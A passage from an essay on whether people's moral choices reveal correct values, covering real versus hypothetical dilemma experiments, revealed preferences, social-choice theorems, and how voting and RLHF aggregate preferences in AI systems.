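### Real money and real shocks

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that a stranger in another room would receive a series of 20 painful electric shocks. Spending £1 prevented a shock, and spending less weakened it. Participants kept whatever they didn't spend, multiplied by a random number of up to ten. After each decision they watched a video of the stranger's hand reacting, which they believed was live. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment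 and said what they would do.

Participants with real money kept £12.52 on average, and those who imagined it kept £1.53. The researchers also described the experiment to 88 other people, and 74% of them wrongly predicted that people would keep less when the money and the pain were real.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. The short description asked people whether they would keep the £20 or spend it to stop the shocks. The reported average and spread almost exactly match what we would see if 24 people gave up all the money and two kept all of it. Participants with real money made 20 separate decisions and could compromise on each one.

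In a follow-up, the researchers kept the money and shocks imaginary but added detail. One version had a fuller description, and another took people through all 20 decisions. In the most detailed version, participants also met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock. People kept more money with each step, and in the last they kept about as much as people with real money. Only 15 people did that version, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that people answer short hypothetical questions inaccurately because the questions give them too little information, and that a detailed enough question can predict behavior.

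Keeping the money is selfish, so this experiment doesn't show whether people would actually harm one to spare several. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested that with mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They showed each of 192 students a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks. Of these students, 16% let the five mice be shocked. Of 83 students who read about the same choice, 34% said they would let this happen.

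All the students had also rated the options in ten trolley-style dilemmas. Those who leaned more toward sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button, and each one-unit rise in their dilemma score multiplied the odds by 2.14. For pressing the real button, the odds were multiplied by only 1.35, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect. They concluded that answers to dilemmas are of little use for predicting what people actually do.

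That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A rough 95% interval for the real button, calculated from the reported figures, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both no effect and the effect found for the imaginary button. The students with real cages also reported being 55% certain, on average, that no shock would come, so many of them may have treated the choice as partly hypothetical.

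Later studies did find a connection between what people say and what they do. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether to let two human volunteers receive real electric shocks or redirect the shock to a third. Their earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their decisions. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an essay about that research, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years earlier, and those who had consistently saved the greater number were more likely to do so again when the bonuses were at stake. The stakes were tiny and the decision-maker's own bonus was safe, but it's impressive that a few answers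 predicted anything after so long.

The experiment with human volunteers also shows that a single choice can hide a person's reasons. Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same decision again, and about a third switched. Many wanted to spread the pain fairly, so they spared whoever had just suffered. Others thought two people would bear a shock better together than one would alone, or wanted to leave the matter to fate. A modeler who saw only the first decision would have recorded these people as utilitarians or deontologists.

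### The footbridge in text and in virtual reality

Experimenters can simulate moral dilemmas that they can't stage in real life, such as pushing someone off a footbridge. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) used headsets to place participants on a virtual footbridge and gave them ten seconds to push a large man off it with a joystick or do nothing. Other participants read the story and said whether pushing was acceptable. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists several experiments of this kind, and the table shows some of their results.

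| Experiment | Participants | Favored the sacrifice in text | Made the sacrifice in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, Francis and colleagues, students | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Footbridge, Francis and colleagues, general public | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| Footbridge, another team | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Trolley with a switch | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Trolley with a switch, another team | 60 | 77% | 82% |

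In all five experiments, people more often sacrificed one person to save several in virtual reality, but the gap ranged from 5 to 53 percentage points.

The way Francis and colleagues set up the simulation may partly explain the two largest gaps. Participants first practiced pushing a virtual object when they heard a tone. Then, during the dilemma, a voice told them that they could save the five by pushing the large person, and that if they were going to do it they should do it now. Some of the 70% may have pushed because they thought that was the task. The researchers found that answering written dilemmas with a joystick didn't change people's answers, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the voice or the practice.

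Driving dilemmas give a different result. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, had 85 people choose which of two obstacles to spare, in realistic scenes and in plain text. About half used a headset and had roughly four seconds per choice, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. The method made little difference. In a second study, 93 people made similar choices in a headset, sometimes with less than two seconds to decide. Under every condition in both studies, people spared children about 90% of the time and the elderly about 10%.

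There were two exceptions. Participants in the second study valued the elderly more in the realistic scenes, perhaps because the figures didn't look very old. Age also made less difference to their choices when they had less than two seconds to choose, but that could just mean they made more errors. Several other comparisons were inconclusive, so the studies can't rule out every effect of the method.

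These findings are compatible with the footbridge results. As Sütfeld and colleagues point out, philosophers designed the footbridge case to make two moral ideas conflict, whereas in traffic dilemmas people usually just compare possible victims. Wearing a headset is unlikely to change much for a person who feels no conflict about sparing a child, but someone torn between saving five people and not killing one may be much easier to sway. The participants in the driving studies also had nothing to gain, unlike the people who could keep £20.

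The driving studies show that people give similar answers whether a simulation uses pictures or text. But nobody was in danger in either kind of simulation, so the studies don't show that either one predicts what drivers would do on a road.

### Two theories from one footbridge

Suppose a modeler assumes that each life is worth 1 unit and that pushing someone to their death carries a penalty. Pushing the man saves a net four lives, so its value is 4 minus the penalty. The modeler then uses the softmax rule to find the penalty that matches each figure from the students.

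In text, 20% of the students approved of pushing. The natural logarithm of 0.2/0.8 is −1.39, so the penalty is 5.39, and the rule against pushing outweighs four lives. In virtual reality, 70% pushed. The natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85, so the penalty is 3.15, which is less than the value of four lives. A modeler summarizing each result in one sentence would report a constraint based on what the students said and something close to simple consequentialism based on what they did.

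The modeler could also explain the same figures differently. If the penalty is 4 in both cases, the value of a life rises from 0.65 in text to 1.21 in virtual reality. The headset may have weakened the rule, or it may have made the five people seem more real.

What people do doesn't always look more utilitarian than what they say. The students in virtual reality broke a rule against harm to save more people, but the participants with £20 were less willing to protect a stranger from pain when the choice was real. They gave up £18.47 of the £20 in the imaginary version and £7.48 in the real one. Fitting a theory to their real choices would make people look more selfish, but no more consequentialist.

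### Reasons to distrust deeds and words

Economists have traditionally trusted actions more than words because people can say things without giving anything up. A man who says he would give away half of a lottery jackpot loses nothing by saying so, and his friends may admire him for it. He may also be sincere and still be wrong about himself. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, another comparison of real and imagined dilemmas, points to what psychologists call the hot–cold empathy gap, in which people who are calm predict badly how they will act when they are emotional.

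It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from people trying to look good. Bostyn and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for the mouse result, but they didn't test it. Sütfeld and colleagues gave participants in their second study a questionnaire that measures the tendency to give socially approved answers. That tendency had at most a small effect on their choices about whom to spare. But people may have more to hide when asked whether they would take money to let a stranger suffer.

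Actions are also imperfect evidence of what people value. Weak will can hide their values, as it may have when Tom walked past the collection box. Habit can also affect the data. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* describes a simulator study in which 31 students tended to respond to the right rather than the left, which doesn't reflect a moral view. Self-interest affects actions most when people have something to gain, so the participants who kept the £12.52 may still have believed that they ought to spend it.

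When people say one thing and do another, how much weight to give their behavior depends on what we want to know. To predict how much the next participant will keep, the modeler should use what earlier participants did. To find out what participants believe is right, it would be better to ask them, preferably in enough detail and when they have no reason to show off. To find out what they value, the modeler has to decide how much of their greed was a mistake, which can't be determined from their choices alone.

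### Which choices should count?

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), argued that even a deliberate, well-informed choice can fail to show what a person prefers. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you miserable and you act to stop it, you act partly from sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If hearing about it doesn't affect your well-being but you act because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment, and you may end up worse off than if you had done nothing.

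Sen illustrated this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that's the one he got. This reply works only if the first boy would have enjoyed leaving the large apple to his friend. If he would have done it out of politeness, he still wanted the large one.

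An economist who measures well-being by choices will overestimate how much committed people enjoy their sacrifices. But commitment is some of the best evidence available of which ethical theory people hold, because it shows them acting on a principle even when doing so makes them worse off.

Other economists keep choices as evidence but leave some of them out. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi separated the preferences people show in their behavior from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to add up people's true preferences but exclude antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism or envy. A sadist may be calm and well informed, so excluding his preference requires a moral judgment.

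In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to assume less by ranking one option above another only if the person never, under any circumstances, chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Tom signs up a week in advance to give to charity and then cancels on the day. He has chosen giving at one time and keeping the money at another, so they would rank neither above the other.

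Bernheim and Rangel's method lets an economist discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation, as when someone drinks acid thinking it is beer. This works well for accidents, but Tom understood his situation both times. To reach a definite answer about Tom, an economist has to favor either his choice when planning or his choice when paying, and Bernheim and Rangel designed their method to avoid doing that without further evidence.

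The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a more limited use of choices. In *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), she argues that economists can treat a preference as a pattern in what people choose, without a theory of the psychology behind those choices. They need only enough psychology to know which options people think they have. For example, an economist can record that the acid drinker chose what looked like beer. This is a sensible way to study markets, and it avoids most of the objections above because a preference in this sense need not be good for the person or something they would defend.

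### Feeds that follow clicks

Social media companies face this problem every time they rank posts. They can show people what they are likely to click on and keep reading, or what they say they want to see.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), model a user with an impulsive side that keeps scrolling and a reflective side that judges whether the time was well spent. As an invented example, suppose the time each post takes is worth 2 units to the user. One feed has posts that she values at 3 on reflection, and she stops after ten, for a net gain of 10. Another has posts that she values at 1 but finds hard to resist, and she reads 40, for a net loss of 40. A company that measures engagement will see four times as much on the second feed and conclude that she likes that feed better.

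Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each participant, they collected the posts that the engagement-based ranking had chosen and the posts that a chronological feed would have shown. The engagement-based ranking showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Participants didn't prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but people might also have seen more posts that matched their views.

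A modeler who inferred people's values from their clicks would find a much stronger taste for political fights than one who inferred them from survey answers. The answers may be unreliable, since few people like to admit that they enjoy watching strangers insult each other. They also depend on the question. Asking "Do you want to see posts like this?" could produce a different feed from asking "Is this post good for public debate?", even though both feeds would be based on stated preferences.

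### What should AI learn from spending?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects market pressure to lead companies to build AI systems that serve the ordinary preferences people reveal through their spending, even when these differ from what people would call right. For example, people might decide after long reflection that eating meat is wrong. But few of them are doing that reflecting, and they buy meat now, so on his view AI systems would help them get it.

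This prediction could be accurate even if such systems would be bad, but it may exaggerate the conflict between what people say and what they buy. Most people who buy meat also say that eating it is acceptable, so their words and their spending agree. Moral views also affect spending through boycotts, and they affect what companies can sell through laws and public campaigns. Many companies have promised to use only cage-free eggs even though few of their customers were buying them. When a shopper buys the cheapest eggs and then signs a petition against cages, both actions are behavior, but sales data include only the purchase.

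There is also some evidence that language models don't simply copy the behavior they predict from people. In the crime-reporting cases from *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, six models' own decisions matched their judgments of what was right more closely than their predictions of what people would do. But these decisions were also only answers to questions, and the models might act differently in a real case.

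Someone who designs such a system could have good reasons to follow either record. Following people's purchases respects their decisions and keeps the designer from overriding them, while following their considered answers respects the standards they use to judge their own behavior. These reasons concern autonomy and well-being, and a better fit to either record wouldn't make them stronger or weaker. Letting users choose doesn't avoid the problem. If most of them say they want the feed based on their answers but keep opening the one based on their clicks, the company still has to decide which choice to count.

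## Does combining many people's choices yield a moral verdict?

Combining many people's choices yields a verdict only after someone has picked an aggregation rule, which turns many preferences or judgments into one. Reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same choices, and the choices don't show which rule is right. Some common rules add up scores, so a system can look utilitarian even if none of the people who supplied the data were utilitarians.

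### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people have to live under the same policy, either A or B. Sixty of them each value A at 1 and B at 0. The other forty each value A at 0 and B at 3.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 votes | 40 votes | A |
| Softmax model fitted to the pooled choices | 0.41 | 0 | A |
| Sum of utilities | 60 | 120 | B |

The pooled model treats all 100 choices as if one person had made them. The natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.41, so the model assigns A a value 0.41 higher than B's. This is in effect a voting rule, though a modeler might not think of it as one, because treating the forty choices of B as noise around a single set of values settles the disagreement in favor of the sixty choices of A.

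The table assumes that everyone always chooses the policy they prefer. If people follow the softmax rule instead, the sixty choose A 73% of the time and the forty choose it 5% of the time. A then gets about 46% of the choices, so the pooled model picks B. Mistakes help the forty because people with weak preferences make more of them, so the data partly reflect how strong people's preferences are. If everyone's choices were twice as sensitive to value, A would get 53% and win again.

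Adding different people's utilities also requires a common scale. Someone who always chooses B might value it at 3 or at 0.3. Someone who chooses it 95% of the time might care a lot about it, or might just be decisive. Their choices alone can't show that B matters three times as much to one person as A does to another.

### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking that meets four conditions:

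- The group ranking is complete and consistent, so a group that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.
- No single person's preferences always determine the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because its results can be circular. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

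Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings of the options. Adding up utilities avoids the theorem, but it requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and rankings don't contain the information needed to do that.

Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that seems to favor adding. It has three premises. Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Society's preferences satisfy them too. And if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

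W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

Under the premise about indifference, society's ranking can depend only on each person's expected utility. For each person and for society, a 50% chance of an outcome contributes half of that outcome's utility, and only a weighted sum preserves this relationship. The weights can be unequal, since making them equal requires a common scale for people's utilities and a further premise that everyone counts the same.

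The economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about society. Suppose two patients equally need the same kidney. With equal weights, tossing a coin has the same total expected utility as giving the kidney to one of them, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Anyone who strictly prefers it for that reason has to reject the premise.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's sum need not be utilitarian even if all the theorem's premises are true. The utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles, and may not measure how well off people are. Suppose everyone is cautious, and the square root of a person's well-being represents their choices among gambles. One policy leaves two people with well-being of 100 and 0, and another leaves them both with 36. A utilitarian prefers the unequal policy, because its total well-being is 100 rather than 72. Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights,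 is higher for the equal policy, at 12 rather than 10. Harsanyi could reply that people's choices among gambles are the best measure of how much outcomes matter to them, but that would be an extra premise about well-being.

The premises place few limits on what people care about. A person whose utility drops whenever someone breaks a promise enters the sum in the same way as a person who cares only about pleasure. Aggregation can therefore produce a utilitarian form even if no individual is a utilitarian. However, the premises exclude absolutists, because their preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

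### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a system that decides whom a self-driving car should hit. They modeled each visitor by fitting weights for 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls in a group and whether the group was crossing legally. They then averaged the weights over all visitors. The system picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights.

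This is the same as picking the outcome with the highest average score among voters, so the system has a utilitarian form. Its decisions could still follow a rule, because if every voter put an enormous penalty on hitting people who were crossing legally, the system would too. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the "utility" in another model of the Moral Machine data measures only what people prefer, whereas utilitarian philosophers mean something valuable in itself.

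Noothigattu and colleagues proved that any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never penalizes an option for gaining support would rank the system's choice first or tied for first. The choice of rule can still matter, because the proof applies to the averaged model, in which all disagreement is random variation around one set of scores. Averaging has already settled the real disagreements by that point. Among the sixty and the forty, the average score is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so all these rules would elect B if applied to the averaged model, even though the hundred people themselves would elect A.

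The researchers tested how often averaging changes the result by comparing it with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. They applied the count to rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so conflicts like the one between the sixty and the forty seem to be rare in these data.

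That test couldn't show whether the models described the voters accurately, and about 14 choices per voter is very little data for fitting 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features, models fitted to 30 choices per voter produced the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84% of the time. Averaging also gives consistent voters more influence than erratic voters with the same priorities, because consistent choices produce larger fitted weights.

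### Who gets a kidney first?

Kidney exchanges arrange donor swaps among patients whose own willing donors are incompatible with them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a survey to decide which patients should have priority. The survey described eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each of 289 people chose between every pair of patients. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6.4%.

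The researchers' algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses weights from the survey to break ties. In simulations, it matched the most favored kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favored kind. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind.

The researchers, not the survey participants, decided to put the number of transplants first. They did so because they hadn't asked participants to compare different numbers of patients, such as two young patients with three old ones. Someone who inferred values from the algorithm's matches would find that it always saves as many patients as possible, and might wrongly conclude that the participants had asked for this.

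Noothigattu and colleagues criticize using these weights to measure social benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but saving that patient isn't necessarily nine times as valuable. Nearly everyone might agree on a choice even when the difference in value is small. Freedman and colleagues raise the same doubt. When they replaced the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed. The sizes of the weights would matter much more in a system willing to save fewer patients in order to save favored ones.

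### The vote hidden in preference learning

Chatbot developers also combine people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask many people which of two answers is better, fit a single reward function to all the choices with the softmax rule, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the function scores highly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting one reward function to many people's choices amounts to a Borda count when people differ in ways the function can't represent. If the data cover every pair of options equally, this procedure ranks each option by its average chance of being chosen over each of the others.

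A Borda count can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose there is a third policy, C, and the sixty rank the policies A-B-C while the forty rank them B-C-A.

| Policy | Share preferring it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B wins, but A would have won if C had not been in the comparison, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This breaks Arrow's third condition and lets developers change the result by changing which answers they ask people to compare. The rule also rewards lying, because if the sixty falsely rank B last, B's average drops to 40% and A wins.

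Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but badly hurts those who need the grants to afford college.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't necessarily fix this. The researchers proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average utility. The learned ranking matches average utility if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every option, but this condition fails when one option matters enormously to a few people.

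The researchers' own method estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number, so developers can see where people or standards conflict. They tested it on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, one model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 13% of cases, down from 32%. This scoring is useful, but it's another aggregation rule, closer to protecting the worst-off person than to adding up everyone's utility.

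### How far can the result fall short?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility such methods can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 could leave people with half the average utility they might have had.

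They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people follow the softmax rule with sensitivity β. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5.

The proof uses a population in which a minority's strong preference doesn't show up in the combined choices. For example, let β be 5, and suppose about a fifth of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special option, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so the population's choices between any two options split almost evenly. The special option has a higher average utility than the others, about 0.2 compared with 0.08,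 but no method can identify it from these data.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat more than half the time. When β is large, RLHF's distortion can be at least about twice as high. It can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behavior, as developers usually require.

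These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility any real chatbot loses. They also depend on a moral standard. Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as a minimal requirement, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off might accept a lower average.

### How do people combine other people's interests?

Another approach is to find out which rule people themselves use. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to choose one drink for two hotel guests, given how much each guest would enjoy it. One problem had these options:

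| Drink | Guests' enjoyment | Total | Worst-off guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 |

Drink 3 gives the guests the highest total happiness, drink 2 is best for the worst-off guest, drink 1 leaves the smallest gap between guests, and drink 4 makes one guest as happy as possible. About 35 people did each version of the task, with 20 problems each. The researchers used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight participants gave to each aim. Protecting the worst-off guest explained the choices best, whether the manager was a human or a robot and whether the guests were friends or strangers.

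The result was less clear when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. Harsanyi and Rawls both used thought experiments like this, but Harsanyi concluded that people should maximize average utility and Rawls that they should protect the worst-off. In the study, even the answer to which rule people use depended on how the researchers combined the participants' choices. When they fitted one set of weights to everyone's choices, protecting the worst-off got 0.52 and maximizing the total got 0.48. When they fitted each participant separately and averaged the weights, the happiest guest's enjoyment stood out instead of the total.

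People might also choose differently when lives are at stake than when they are choosing drinks. If they disagree about which rule to use, someone would need another rule to combine their opinions.

### Outvoted minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study how the averaging used by Noothigattu and colleagues affects minorities. They model two groups, each with uniform priorities, and scale everyone's weights to the same overall size. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the cases on which the groups disagree. Under their formula, a minority of 30% wins 26% of disputed cases if the groups agree on half of all cases, and 13% if they agree on a sixth.

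A separate majority vote on each case would be worse for the minority than averaging, because the minority would lose every dispute. But averaging gives it little protection if people answer strategically, since the majority can exaggerate its priorities until the average matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two groups settle on answers that neither would gain by changing, the majority wins every dispute.

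Following the priorities of one randomly chosen person would give the minority its 30% on average and remove any reason to lie, but it would also leave a life-and-death policy to chance. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people may need to discuss their disagreements as well as vote, since discussion could change what they want.

Giving a minority influence in proportion to its size isn't always fairer than majority rule. If a 30% minority wants self-driving cars to spare members of its own ethnic group first, it has no obvious claim to win 30% of disputes. Whether the majority is oppressing them depends on what they want and why, which their share of the population doesn't show.

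### Unstable answers and missing voters

Aggregation also assumes that each person has a settled view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some pairs repeated. The larger of their two studies had 52 participants who answered enough questions to analyze. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, but only 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial cases. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

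People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste, because they took longer over the unusual answers. They also changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar priority.

Random changes in both directions would largely cancel out in a big enough group. They matter more in close cases, such as one where participants chose the more popular patient only 53% of the time. It also matters why people change their answers. If someone has thought harder and reached a better view, the latest answer should replace the earlier ones, but if the change is random, averaging the answers makes more sense. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which also repeated kidney cases across sessions, takes its title from this problem.

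Averaging can't remove mistakes that most people share. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the paper on Delphi, gives the example of prejudice against Roma people, which majorities in parts of Europe hold. It contrasts moral judgments with a famous contest in which the average guess at an ox's weight was nearly right. There is no way to check a moral average comparable to weighing the ox.

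A biased sample adds another problem. Freedman and colleagues, for example, recruited participants from an online marketplace for small tasks. Someone has to decide which population should count before anyone can correct such a sample. A kidney exchange could consult the public, or only patients, donors and surgeons. In a related project with a Pittsburgh food charity, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. These voters knew the work well, but someone still had to decide that they were the right people to ask.

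### A fair decision or a correct one?

People can defend voting-based ethics without claiming that votes discover moral truths. Because ethicists haven't agreed on the correct principles, Noothigattu and colleagues propose relying on society's judgment when a decision can't wait. They would use the vote only when neither technical ways of avoiding a crash nor legal rules settle what to do. Kidney exchanges also have to break ties, and committees often set the existing weights in an opaque and ad hoc way. A procedure that gives everyone an equal say can give the losers a reason to accept the result. A coin toss can do the same for two people who want the last seat on a bus, though nobody thinks it shows who deserves the seat.

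This is a better defense than claiming the majority is right, but it works only if the procedure is fair, and a survey isn't automatically fair. The 289 people in the kidney study earned a dollar each for choosing between fictional patients. Real patients who would have lost priority had no vote and no chance to object. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and say patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have a say first.

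Even a fair vote needs limits. Most participants in the kidney study rejected race as a reason to prioritize some patients, but protection from discrimination shouldn't depend on survey results. Within such limits, democratic legitimacy might justify a kidney exchange in following the rule people voted for, but it wouldn't show that the rule was morally correct. Two towns could hold equally fair votes, one giving priority to younger patients and the other to those who had waited longest, and neither vote would show that the other town had made a mistake.

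## Can facts about what people choose show what they ought to do?

Facts about what people choose can't show what they ought to do without a further premise about morality. Philosophers and economists have defended several such premises, but none of the five main ones lets us reliably infer that a theory is correct from the fact that it fits people's choices. Some already assume a moral theory, and others support only a weaker conclusion.

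### What Hume's point rules out

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually restate his complaint as a claim about valid arguments, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use a version by the philosopher Daniel Singer, who holds that no valid argument has only non-normative premises and a "relevantly normative" conclusion. For example, "few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical" isn't valid, and adding more facts about how rarely people are honest wouldn't make it valid.

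The word "relevantly" excludes a logical trick. If grass is green, it follows that either grass is green or everyone ought to give to charity, because an either-or statement is true whenever either half is true. The conclusion contains an "ought", but it gives nobody a reason to give to charity.

Even if Hume is right, there can be moral truths, and facts can matter to ethics. If people ought to keep their promises, the fact that you promised to feed a neighbor's cat helps show that you ought to feed it. Moral opinions could also be evidence of what people ought to do, even if they don't logically guarantee it. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees doesn't guarantee that the room is hot, but it's good evidence because thermometers are reliable. Someone who treats moral opinions as evidence needs a similar reason to trust them.

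### A test case

The inference from a fitted model to a moral conclusion has this form:

1. People's choices best fit theory T.
2. [A bridge premise.]
3. So T is correct.

This argument becomes valid if we add the premise that whichever theory best fits people's choices is correct, but it is harder to find a premise that makes the argument valid and is also true.

In a hypothetical society of 100 adults, 95 are free and five are enslaved. The free adults all accept slavery. They buy and sell people, return runaways, and sincerely say that nothing is wrong with this. The enslaved adults reject it. The theory that best fits the society's behavior predicts nearly everyone's choices, and it gives a free person's interests 50 times the weight of an enslaved person's. If the best-fitting theory were always correct, slavery in this society would be permissible. It isn't, so the best-fitting theory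 is not always correct.

Kim and colleagues cite slavery as a counterexample to a similar premise, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. They consider the reply that designers can keep bad behavior out of the data. A robotic wheelchair, for example, learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people. Designers who select well-behaved pedestrians are applying an ethical principle before the machine learns anything.

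### "Satisfying people's preferences is what is good"

Economists often use preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, finds the same idea behind common ways of training AI. The idea is appealing because it lets people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. A planner who ignored their preferences would have to impose some other view of the good life.

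A claim about what is good doesn't establish what is right. A deontologist can agree that satisfying preferences is good and still forbid lying as a way to satisfy more of them. To get to preference utilitarianism, we have to add that people ought to maximize the good. That premise is already a form of consequentialism, so an argument that starts from it can't also support consequentialism.

These premises also make it irrelevant which theory fits people's choices. Suppose everyone in a town refuses to lie whatever the consequences, so that a strict Kantian theory fits their behavior perfectly. A preference utilitarian would still think the right act is the one that satisfies preferences most, including the townspeople's preference for honesty. The same would be true if the town were full of egoists. A preference utilitarian can learn from people's choices what they want, but not whether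 preference utilitarianism is correct.

In the slave society, the verdict depends on how strong people's preferences are. If each of the 95 free people prefers keeping slavery with a strength of 1 and each of the 5 enslaved people prefers freedom with a strength of 10, the total is 95 to 50 in favor of slavery. If each enslaved person prefers freedom with a strength of 30, the total is 150 to 95 against it. Most people think slavery would be wrong in both cases.

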